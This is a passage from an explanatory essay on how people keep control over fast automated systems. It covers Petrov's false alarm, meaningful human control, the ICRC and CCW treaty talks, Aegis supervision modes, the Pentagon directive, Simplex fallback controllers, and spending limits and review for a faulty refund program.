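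If the alarm was as likely to be real as false, dismissing it was the better choice as long as confirming a false alarm would have done more harm than missing a real one. It probably would have, since a false confirmation could have led to nuclear war, while radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes later. A program that forwarded every high-confidence launch report would have forwarded this one, because the system rated it highly reliable.

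Petrov's case supports human approval only when the operator has minutes to decide. In the half-second a C-RAM operator has, Petrov could not have waited for the radar or asked himself why anyone would attack with five missiles. He would have had only the false warning on his screen.

It is also a single case, famous because it ended well. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the attack. Other military crews have had minutes to decide and still shot down the wrong aircraft.

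### Meaningful human control

Petrov had time, a second source of information and enough expertise to disagree with a computer. Campaigners call this kind of control "meaningful human control", a phrase the British disarmament group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 wanted the government to explain what it counted as control, and argued that people should have meaningful control over each attack.

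Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out the idea more fully in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. They started from the premise that a machine should not apply force with no human control at all. They added that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not in control either. They asked for:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
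- accurate information for the user about the intended result, the weapon and the surroundings
- human judgement at the right time, with a chance to intervene
- people who will answer for what happens.

These requirements overlap with the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective supervisors, especially knowledge and the power to change the outcome. But Roff and Moyes also set requirements for the weapon itself. An attentive operator with a working button would still lack meaningful control if nobody could predict the weapon's behaviour.

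The phrase does not specify how much an "individual attack" includes. If a drone flies for six hours and strikes thirty vehicles, one approval at take-off could cover a single attack or thirty. The ICRC treats each selection and engagement of a target as a separate attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Some states instead assess military advantage over an attack "as a whole", though the ICRC insists that even this must have defined limits. Two governments could therefore both endorse meaningful human control but require very different numbers of approvals.

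Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control while the weapon is in use. It recommends that militaries consider designing and using autonomous systems at human speed.

### When there are only seconds

Human approval is hardest to justify in fast defences. If an Iron Dome operator approves every recommendation because there is no time to do anything else, the approval adds a delay and gives investigators someone to blame, but adds hardly any judgement. Such approval would satisfy a law that required a person to approve each shot, yet the machine would in effect still be deciding.

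The ICRC proposes restricting where and how armed forces use weapons that can fire without human approval of each shot. It notes that forces have used such weapons for years, such as active protection systems, which shield vehicles from incoming rockets, and close-in guns, which defend against missiles. These systems mostly aim at objects that are military by nature, in places where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who can intervene.

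The ICRC wants a treaty that would make such limits compulsory for every autonomous weapon the treaty does not ban. Such a weapon could attack only objects that are military by nature. Its users would have to limit its operating time, its area of operation and the number of targets it engages, and could use it only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. As far as feasible, a person would have to supervise it and be able to intervene and switch it off in time. If that is not feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or disable itself.

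Limits on a weapon's targets, area and operating time make it easier for a commander to judge its possible strikes beforehand. A ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles, for one hour in an empty stretch of sea, has few possible targets. A drone that looks for trucks over a town all day has far more, and no commander could check them all before launch.

The ICRC also denies that speed excuses an army from taking precautions. If a weapon acts too fast for a person to prevent civilian harm, and a slower weapon would leave enough time to do so, the law may require the attacker to use the slower one. This matters most in a planned attack, where the attacker usually has a choice of weapons, whereas a crew defending itself against a rocket may have no slower weapon that works.

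This reply answers the objection by replacing approval of each shot in missile defence with preset limits and supervision. That seems reasonable for a gun that shoots down mortar rounds, but an object that is military by nature can have people inside. The ICRC's own examples include fighter jets, warships and armoured personnel carriers. Its proposed ban on targeting people directly would not stop an autonomous weapon from destroying a troop carrier whose passengers had decided to surrender.

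### From principle to binding rules

Governments have found human control easiest to agree on for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Their statement was a political commitment with no means of verification. It did not expressly cover the warning systems that inform that decision, which is where the fault arose in Petrov's case.

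A supplier can also try to impose limits by contract. AP reported in June 2026 that the AI company Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. Anthropic sued after President Donald Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its chatbot, Claude, and Hegseth tried to label the company a supply chain risk. US policy does not require a human in the loop, so permission for "any lawful use" would not guarantee one.

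A treaty would apply to every supplier in the countries that joined it. The main forum for negotiating one is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose existing protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before its Review Conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026, a group of governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to spend one year negotiating a binding protocol based on those elements.

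The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. States gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument, but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) named Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding result.

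The opponents were a minority, but the convention works by consensus, so a few states can block what the rest want. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC cited the 163 states that in October had backed a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

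UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and told A News and other reporters that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately. The experts are due to recommend a legal form in 2028. Supporters could also take the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a few opponents could not block them but could still refuse to join the treaty.

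## The case for a supervisor who can stop the machine

Most of the fast defences where requiring human approval is hardest to justify put a person on the loop instead. At least 30 countries had air and missile defences with such a supervised mode by 2015, according to Defense One (2015).

On-the-loop supervision keeps the machine's speed because no shot waits for approval. The crew doesn't have to approve obvious engagements, so it can concentrate on whatever looks wrong. Most importantly, a supervisor can stop a faulty weapon that might otherwise keep firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

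### How a crew supervises Aegis

Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system, connects a ship's radar to its weapons through a computer called Command and Decision. For his book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, watched sailors operate Aegis in a simulator.

Much of the supervision happens before the ship sails. Months ahead, a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors writes "doctrine statements", the rules that govern how the computer responds to each kind of threat. The rules might let it fire automatically at cruise missiles but make it wait for a sailor before firing at aircraft. The captain approves the statements. When the ship reaches its destination, the crew activates them with the weapons disabled, to check that nothing in the area would make the ship fire in peacetime.

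An engagement then runs roughly as follows:

1. The radar detects an object and the system starts a "track", a running record of its position and movement.
2. The crew and the computer classify the track by its speed, height, course and any transponder signal.
3. Command and Decision compares the track with the active doctrine statements.
4. If a statement applies, the computer carries out as much of the engagement as the statement allows.
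5. The missile launches only if an officer has turned a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, to green. At red, no voltage reaches the weapons.
6. The crew can still destroy the missile in flight.

How much the computer does in the fourth step depends on the setting.

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the track | Prepare the shot and fire |
| Semi-Auto | Prepares part of the shot | Decide whether to fire |
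| Auto SM | Prepares more of the shot | Take a positive action before firing |
| Auto-Special | Fires at any track that meets the statement's conditions | Nothing, but they can stop it |

Only Auto-Special puts the crew on the loop. Only the captain can activate doctrine, unless the captain has delegated that authority in writing to the tactical action officer on watch. Captain Pete Galluch, who ran the Navy's Aegis training centre, told Scharre that he was comfortable sailing the Gulf for months with no doctrine active. He said he would use Auto-Special when cruise missiles were arriving from several directions and a watch of ten or twelve people was also directing fighters and fighting off patrol boats, because "you can get overwhelmed".

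In American air defence, "hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and, if possible, to stop missiles already in the air from reaching their targets. An Aegis crew can turn the key back to red to prevent further launches and press a button to destroy a missile in flight. Galluch's team demonstrated the button after an Auto-Special launch, and the simulated missile disappeared from the radar a few seconds later.

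In the Auto-Special demonstration, the officer turned the key to green only after the threat had appeared and back to red as soon as the missile had launched, which came close to approving the shot. The demonstration shows how carefully a trained crew can use the automatic mode, but not how well the crew would supervise it in a heavy attack with the key left at green.

### How many seconds a missile leaves

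A sea-skimming missile flies a few metres above the waves, where the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. The distance at which the radar can first see it, in kilometres, is roughly

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

with both heights in metres. For a radar 16 metres above the water and a missile at 4 metres, this gives 4.12 × (4 + 2), or about 24.7 kilometres. A missile just below the speed of sound, at 300 metres a second, would cover that distance in 82 seconds. A supersonic one at 900 metres a second would take 27.

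The crew can't spend all that time deciding, because the interceptor has to fly too. Suppose that the interceptor averages 900 metres a second, that it must hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship, and that the crew needs three seconds to see that a first interceptor has missed before launching another. The deadlines, counted from the moment the missile comes over the horizon, are then:

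| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Latest first launch that allows two attempts | 66 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Latest launch that allows one attempt | 73 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Missile reaches the ship | 82 seconds | 27 seconds |

These figures are illustrative, and optimistic in assuming that the radar picks up the missile immediately.

In the simulator, a manual launch took well under a minute, Semi-Auto cut the time by more than half, and Auto-Special took only a few seconds. If the manual launch took 40 seconds, the crew would have two attempts at the slow missile but none at the fast one. Against the fast missile, they would have at least one attempt in Semi-Auto and two in Auto-Special. There is therefore time for a human to approve the launch against a single slow missile, but against a fast one, waiting for approval could lose the ship its second attempt,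 or its only one.

Phalanx, the rapid-fire gun that serves as a ship's last defence, leaves much less time. It has its own radars and can search for targets, calculate from their speed and course whether they are threats, aim, fire and correct its aim by tracking its bullets. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by ARI, an American group that campaigns on AI policy, lists Phalanx and Aegis among the weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves under defined conditions.

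If the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, the slow missile is five seconds from the ship and the fast one less than two. The crew can set Phalanx to wait for a firing command, but in those last seconds a person could do little more than press the button by reflex. A hold-fire order stops only the rest of the burst. The crew has to do most of its judging earlier, when it decides whether the gun should be in automatic mode with friendly aircraft nearby.

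### After the first wrong shot

The main objection to on-the-loop supervision is that the supervisor may not learn of a fault until the weapon fires at the wrong target. Scharre (2016) accepts this in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* and writes that people in or on the loop may not prevent a failure but can limit the damage.

He measures the risk by "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before somebody corrects it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it reaches and how long the correction takes. For example, suppose a ship with 90 interceptors wrongly launches one every three seconds. If a supervisor stops it after eight seconds, it will have launched three. With nobody aboard to stop it, it could launch all 90 in about four and a half minutes.

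Preventing a second mistaken shot matters more when a machine fired the first than when a person did. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who investigated accidents with the US Army's Patriot missile system, told Scharre that another person in the same position might have judged the situation differently. But a machine with the same software would probably repeat the mistake, as would every other machine of its type. After one wrong shot, a supervisor therefore has reason to suspect the whole fleet and can intervene before another machine makes the same error.

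This reply is much weaker when the first shot does most of the harm, as in 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner and killed 290 people. The destroy button helps here because it lets the supervisor stop the missile after launch. At the speeds assumed above, an interceptor would take about 18 seconds to meet an airliner 20 kilometres away that was approaching at 200 metres a second. A supervisor who realised the mistake in the first ten seconds or so could still save the aircraft. But the launch itself would not show that the target was wrong, so the supervisor would need other evidence.

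The reply also does not help with a weapon that can attack only once, such as the Harpy. This munition circles over a wide area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives into it and is destroyed. A supervisor would have to intervene before the dive or, after a mistake, prevent further launches.

Scharre considers a self-driving car's steering wheel "merely the illusion of control" in dense motorway traffic, especially if the driver isn't paying attention.

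Paul Scharre doesn't think the experience with Aegis justifies weapons that hunt for targets unsupervised. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, he argues that the speed of incoming threats forces defenders to automate their reactions, but that a person can still switch the system off. The equivalent of an unsupervised offensive weapon would be an Aegis ship with no one aboard, set to Auto-Special and turned toward enemy territory. When Scharre put a similar idea to Captain Galluch, Galluch had no immediate answer, and it had apparently never occurred to him.

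### The Pentagon's exception for fast defences

Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

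The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon completes its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it can't, it stops or gets further input from an operator. Before fielding, they also check that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it doesn't work as intended. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

The Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from this senior review if they provide local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks". To qualify, they must defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, and their targets must be military equipment, which can include crewed aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators and a legal review.

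The directive also exempts supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels deployed on operations, even when the attack is neither time-critical nor a saturation attack. The usual justification is weaker here, because no crew will die if the defence waits for approval and fails.

Under the 2023 directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator selects individual targets or a discrete group, such as a particular flight of aircraft. An Aegis doctrine statement that covers all cruise missiles would not qualify, because it specifies only a type of target. In Auto-Special, Aegis is therefore an autonomous weapon with an operator supervising it.

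The directive's definition of operator supervision is also consistent with Scharre's reply about the second shot. Operators must be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". They don't have to be able to prevent the first wrong shot, unless that shot alone would do unacceptable damage. The directive doesn't specify in how many seconds operators must be able to intervene, or how much damage is unacceptable.

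US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 doesn't define "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. People can therefore exercise the required judgment when they write the rules, activate the weapon or watch it operate, so a Phalanx crew could meet the requirement without judging any particular shot.

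Deveraux (2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate judgement across the whole engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. ARI likewise argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and wants weapons certified before the Pentagon awards a contract. Both arguments are persuasive for Phalanx, whose operator has very little time, but they overlook the value of the Aegis crew's ability to destroy a missile after launch.

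### From missile defence to targeting in general

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish it, but Bloomberg News obtained a copy. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems.

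The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. The document also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of its AI tools, but in Auto-Special mode, Aegis can fire without anyone approving the shot.

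The short reaction times in missile defence give only limited support for this wider use of human monitoring. A ship's crew has seconds to respond because the enemy has already fired. An army planning to bomb a headquarters can often wait for approval without losing the target. Mobile targets may leave less time, but few will require a decision within the 12 seconds that a supersonic missile might allow.

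On 5 June, President Trump ordered a revision of the weapons directive. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and called for annual reviews from then on. The memorandum requires AI used for national security to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". An on-the-loop system could satisfy that definition, because the definition does not mention prior approval.

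The memorandum also restricts who can stop a system. It requires the government to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system that government forces depend on, or prevent them from using it. An operator could still have an off switch.

The 90 days ended on 3 September, but as of early December 2026 the 2023 directive still appears to be the latest public version.

Congress may set more specific requirements. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but says more about what it involves. Weapons would have to:

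- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an engagement
- have fail-safes that permit manual control
- give operators adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target.

The draft would also write the Pentagon's review process into law, create a register of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The supervision requirement, read literally, could rule out weapons that operate beyond radio contact. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and the draft's provisions will bind the Pentagon only if Congress keeps them in the final act. The draft would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that these weapons work as intended, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds,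 Arms Control Today reported.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans on 30 September for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October. The president can create the command under existing law, according to the National Law Review, but the commander needs Senate confirmation, and the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need new legislation. The Senate committee's draft would authorise a similar command.

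The new command's stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. On an Aegis ship, ten or twelve trained people watch one weapon system, which they seldom leave in automatic mode. If the command succeeds, one operator may have to supervise dozens of drones, and would be far less likely than an Aegis crew to spot the first wrong shot in time to stop the second.

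## The case for rules set beforehand

Someone supervising dozens of drones has little time for each one, and a C-RAM operator has half a second even with a single gun. The people who decide beforehand what a machine may do have much longer. A company can spend a week choosing how much money a program may pay out per minute, even though the program makes each payment in milliseconds. On this view, people control a machine-speed system mainly through these earlier decisions, and a supervisor with a stop button is a useful addition.

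An engineer, a lawyer and someone who knows the customers can all check a rule before it takes effect, whereas a veto is left to whoever is on duty. They can also test the rule on last year's records and count the mistakes it would have made, which they can't do with an operator's future decisions. The machine then applies the rule the same way at any hour. It will also repeat any mistake in the rule, but a repeated mistake is easier to find in the records than an occasional lapse of attention.

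### Limits, permissions and expiry dates

The simplest rules are hard limits on the size, rate, area and duration of what a machine does. Suppose a crop-spraying drone may release at most 0.1 litres per burst, spray at most ten bursts a minute, and fly over only one field for at most 20 minutes. It can then release at most 0.1 × 10 × 20 = 20 litres, all of it on that field. The farmer can work this out without knowing how the drone recognises weeds. The area limit fails if the drone's satellite navigation is wrong, but a tank that holds only 20 litres enforces the quantity limit without any software.

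A hard limit can bind people as well as machines. Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, reported that Airbus, unlike Boeing, programs hard limits into its flight computers. Airbus argued that the limits let pilots reach the aircraft's maximum performance more consistently, with less risk of over-controlling it. But a pilot with a good reason to exceed a limit can't do so.

A list of permitted actions limits the kinds of action a machine may take. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an AI agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may make, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. An office assistant might have permission to read a calendar and draft emails but not to send them. A list of permitted actions blocks any action the designers forgot to consider, whereas a list of forbidden actions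 would allow it. However, the list restricts almost nothing if it includes an entry as broad as "run any command".

Pre-authorised responses make a machine act, whereas limits and lists restrain it. A waterworks could decide in advance that a valve will close whenever the flow doubles and the pressure halves within ten seconds. Aegis doctrine statements, the relay settings on power lines and the containment playbooks of cyber defenders work similarly. Because a false trigger causes an unwanted action, it helps to require two independent signals, such as readings from a flow meter and a pressure gauge. The rule should also specify how long the valve stays shut and who may reopen it.

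Authority can also expire unless someone renews it. On many trains, the brakes come on if the driver lets go of a handle or pedal. In the same way, an operator could authorise a drone for ten minutes at a time. If the radio fails or the operator walks away, the authority lapses without anyone sending a stop command. As at level 5, the machine stops if it receives no signal from the operator, but the operator doesn't have to approve each act.

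Short terms limit what an unsupervised machine can do, but renewing them takes up the operator's attention. With ten-minute terms, an operator in charge of twelve drones would make 576 renewals in an eight-hour shift, more than one a minute, and would probably stop checking the drones before renewing. One-hour terms would need only 96 renewals but could leave a drone unsupervised for most of an hour. Designers also have to decide what a drone does if its term expires in flight, including where it lands.

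### A simpler controller in reserve

Another kind of preset rule transfers control to a simpler program when the main one goes wrong. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has a complex controller that performs well but can't be fully verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified as safe, and a decision module that switches between them. Power steering follows the same principle, because a mechanical link lets the driver steer if the power fails.

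*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a demonstration in which a computer balanced a rod on a moving cart. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers reported that the audience could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some engineers see this as a way to certify advanced controllers that current standards can't accommodate. They verify the simple controller, the monitor and the switching logic thoroughly, so the complex controller needs less proof.

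The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, gives a formula for why the backup should be simple. The chance that a program runs without failure for a time t is

R = e^(−kCt/E)

where C is the program's complexity, E is the effort spent on making it reliable, and k is a constant. Suppose that a program built with the whole budget runs for ten years on average before it fails. It has a 22% chance of lasting 15 years. If the developers instead split the budget among three equally complex versions that decide by majority vote, the chance falls below 0.1%. If they split it evenly between the complex program and a backup one-tenth as complex, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two still works. The calculation assumes that the programs fail independently and that the voting and switching never fail, so it flatters both alternatives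 to the single program.

The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still recover. Engineers call a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from that point on. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, gives the example of a remote-controlled car driving at three metres a second towards a wall three metres away. The car is safe now but won't be in a second.

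In Crenshaw's example, the car must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the wall, and the complex controller may drive it only while it is at least 0.75 metres away. The difference of 0.25 metres equals the error that she allows in the software's estimate of the car's position. A fast car needs more room, because it keeps moving until the next check and then has to brake:

switching distance = 0.5 + position error + speed × time between checks + speed² / (2 × braking)

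Suppose the decision module checks every 0.05 seconds and the car can brake at 4 metres per second squared. The module has to switch about 0.9 metres from the wall if the car is moving at one metre a second, and about 2 metres away at three metres a second. The difference is mostly because tripling the speed multiplies the braking distance by nine.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method in which designers shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long the system waits between checks. If the margin is too wide, the simple controller takes over from the better, complex one unnecessarily. The more accurately designers know which states are recoverable, the better they can avoid this, as *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*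 (2026) points out. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version in which the complex controller regains control once the system is safe and stable.

All of this requires a simple, safe behaviour. Crenshaw notes that Simplex is useless for tasks that don't divide into a minimum set of features and a desired set. The car can brake, but a warship under missile attack has no equivalent safe action, since holding fire may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

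### A spending limit from start to finish

The faulty refund program from the earlier example paid out £200 a second, or £12,000 a minute. Suppose it serves an online shop for ten hours a day. On an ordinary day the shop owes its customers £45,000 in refunds, made up of £50 a minute for 540 minutes, £200 a minute for 50 busier minutes and £800 a minute for the ten busiest.

The shop considers three limits on how much the program may pay in any minute. Any payment above the limit waits for staff approval, and an alarm calls the duty manager. The next table shows the worst case, in which every pound the program pays after the fault begins is a mistake.

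| Limit per minute | Worst loss if the manager arrives after 5 minutes | After 30 minutes | If nobody comes for 10 hours | Good refunds held up on an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | £60,000 | £360,000 | £7,200,000 | None |
| £1,000 | £5,000 | £30,000 | £600,000 | None |
| £300 | £1,500 | £9,000 | £180,000 | £5,000 (11%) |
| £100 | £500 | £3,000 | £60,000 | £12,000 (27%) |

Even the loosest limit removes more than nine-tenths of the loss and holds up no good refunds. Whether the shop should set a lower limit depends on how often it expects a fault. Suppose the manager takes 30 minutes to arrive, and each refund held up costs 2% of its value in staff time and lost goodwill. Lowering the limit from £1,000 to £300 then costs £100 a day and saves £21,000 per fault, which is worthwhile if faults happen more than once every 210 days. Lowering it from £300 to £100 costs another £140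 a day and saves only £6,000 more per fault, which is worthwhile only if faults happen more than once every 43 days. The £100 limit would also set off the alarm in 60 minutes of an ordinary day, and the manager might soon ignore it.

The shop expects about two faults a year and chooses £300. It first tests the limit on last year's payments to check that it would have delayed as few good refunds as calculated. When a fault occurs, the program reaches the limit in a second and a half. The manager arrives half an hour later, stops the program and starts recovering the money. The shop has lost at most £9,000, compared with the £360,000 it could have lost without the limit.

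The shop also needs a daily limit in case the alarm fails or the manager is ill. A cap of £50,000 a day would reduce the worst ten-hour loss from £180,000 to £50,000 without blocking any refunds on an ordinary day. After Christmas, when the refunds due each minute double and the day's total reaches £90,000, the £300 limit would delay £18,000 of refunds and the daily limit another £22,000. The shop could raise the daily limit to £80,000 for a fortnight and then let the increase expire, accepting a larger possible loss in the meantime.

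Neither limit would catch a small, steady fault. If the program overpaid by £8 a minute, it would stay under the daily limit and cause no extra alarms on most days, but it would lose £144,000 in 30 days, nearly three times the loss the daily limit allows in one day.

### Control at a distance

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that people can control an action without being close to it in space or time. This offers a reply to the objection that a manager who set the limit in March was not in control of the program in June. They adapt a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has accepted as their own. For machines, they derive two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

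Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that it would act differently if they were different. The philosophers give the example of an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It worked well on photographs like those it had learned from, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

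Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. This person need not be present when the system acts. A drunk driver may be unable to drive carefully when they crash, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink.

On this account, someone who wrote a rule months earlier can provide control even when an operator who presses a button by reflex does not. But not every rule provides it fully. The shop's limit tracks the owner's wish to avoid a ruinous loss, but not whether a particular customer deserves a refund. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that current autonomous weapons would fail the tracking condition if they started attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings, because they cannot respond to everything that matters there.

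Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider the legal scholar Mark Roorda's argument that commanders can keep control by following NATO's targeting procedures properly, even if no operator takes part in the attack. They agree that nobody has to be present, but deny that following the procedures is enough, because a commander might complete every step without understanding the weapon.

They also suggest simplifying the surroundings instead of the machine. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under meaningful human control in a lane that cyclists can't enter. The philosophical case for rules set beforehand is therefore strongest where people can limit what the machine will meet. Even there, control does not guarantee good behaviour. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is in control of it and is therefore to blame.

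### Where rules fail

People who write rules can't foresee every case. Crenshaw points out that a Simplex system protects only against faults its developers anticipated, and that a faulty sensor could still have made the rod fall in the balancing demonstration. Damage can also invalidate the backup. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure may change how a system moves, so that the original design no longer works. In the car example, worn brakes would make the two-metre switching distance too short. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the basic design also doesn't protect against a crash of the simple controller or the decision module.

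Automation can also hide an unforeseen problem by compensating for it. Cowen and Williams describe an uncrewed boat that increases engine power to hold its position against a strong current. It would do the same if seaweed fouled the propeller, and could then fail suddenly once the engine reached full power. They recommend that the automation show its operator how much it is compensating, well before it reaches that limit.

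The best reply is that some limits work even when nobody foresaw the cause. The £300 limit caps the loss whether it comes from a bug, a thief or a mistyped price. An operator with half a second to react would not handle an unforeseen case any better. This reply is persuasive when the machine can safely do less, but much weaker when inaction is dangerous or when a single permitted act does most of the harm.

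Rules that make sense separately can also conflict. If one rule cuts a warehouse's electricity when a fire starts, and another starts an electric pump for the sprinklers, the pump has no power and the sprinklers stay dry. A site with 40 rules has 780 pairs to check, and some conflicts involve three or more rules.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) addresses this with contracts between components. Each contract lists what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees. The pump's contract would assume a power supply, and the electrician would see that the fire rule doesn't guarantee one. This works if one organisation can inspect all the contracts. Inspection is harder for market limits and relay settings, which belong to many owners, and harder still between hostile armies, which keep their rules secret.

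Third, the people who approve a rule may not understand what they are authorising. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite the war-crimes lawyer Dan Saxon, who listed what a general would need to consider before deploying an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the laws of war in that place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could deactivate it immediately. The two philosophers doubt that commanders can assess all this just because a procedure requires it.

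Knowledge and responsibility may also end up with different people. The programmers may know the weapon's weaknesses but assume the commander is responsible for its use, while the commander accepts that responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Then nobody meets the tracing condition, even though everyone has acted in good faith.

Training can reduce this problem, as can simple limits like those the ICRC proposes on a weapon's targets, area and operating time. These limits let a commander judge the worst case, but not predict which objects the weapon will strike. Before approving a more complicated rule, commanders could predict what it would do in twenty recorded cases and check their predictions against a simulation. A commander who gets many of them wrong isn't ready to approve the rule.

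Old rules also tend to stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. In one anecdote that Sha and colleagues collected from industry, a factory's researchers had found a way to improve the yield and quality of its product. The improvement needed only minor changes to the control software, but the technician who wrote the software had left. The last attempt to modify it had shut down the process at a cost of thousands of dollars, so the line manager refused to try again.

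An expiry date forces someone to reconsider a rule, but it doesn't make changing the rule safer. Sha and colleagues proposed running new software alongside the old on live data, and monitoring the new software's output without using it. The new software takes over only when its output has settled. If several programs have to change together and one switch fails, the system goes back to the old versions. Engineers could introduce a new limit in much the same way, by recording for a month what it would have blocked.

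### Review after the event

Rule-setting becomes a continuing form of control when people review what the machine has done. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that institutions govern AI agents during design, operation and review. For the shop, a useful review would cover the payments that went wrong, those that the limits held up, and a random sample of those that went through without an alarm.

Checking a random sample can reveal the small, steady fault that both limits miss. If about a tenth of the refunds were mistaken and a reviewer checked 30 chosen at random each day, each day's sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one mistaken refund. If the reviewer recognised it, the shop would probably discover the fault within a day or two and lose less than £10,000 instead of £144,000.

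Reviewers can judge whether the rules are too strict by looking at the payments that the limits delayed. If they leave these payments out of a review after an accident, they are likely to tighten the rules, because the loss is obvious and the delays to customers are easy to miss. For each alarm, they can also ask which rule was triggered, whether the information behind it was correct, and what a well-informed person with an hour to think would have done. If that person would repeatedly have acted differently from the machine, the rule needs to change.

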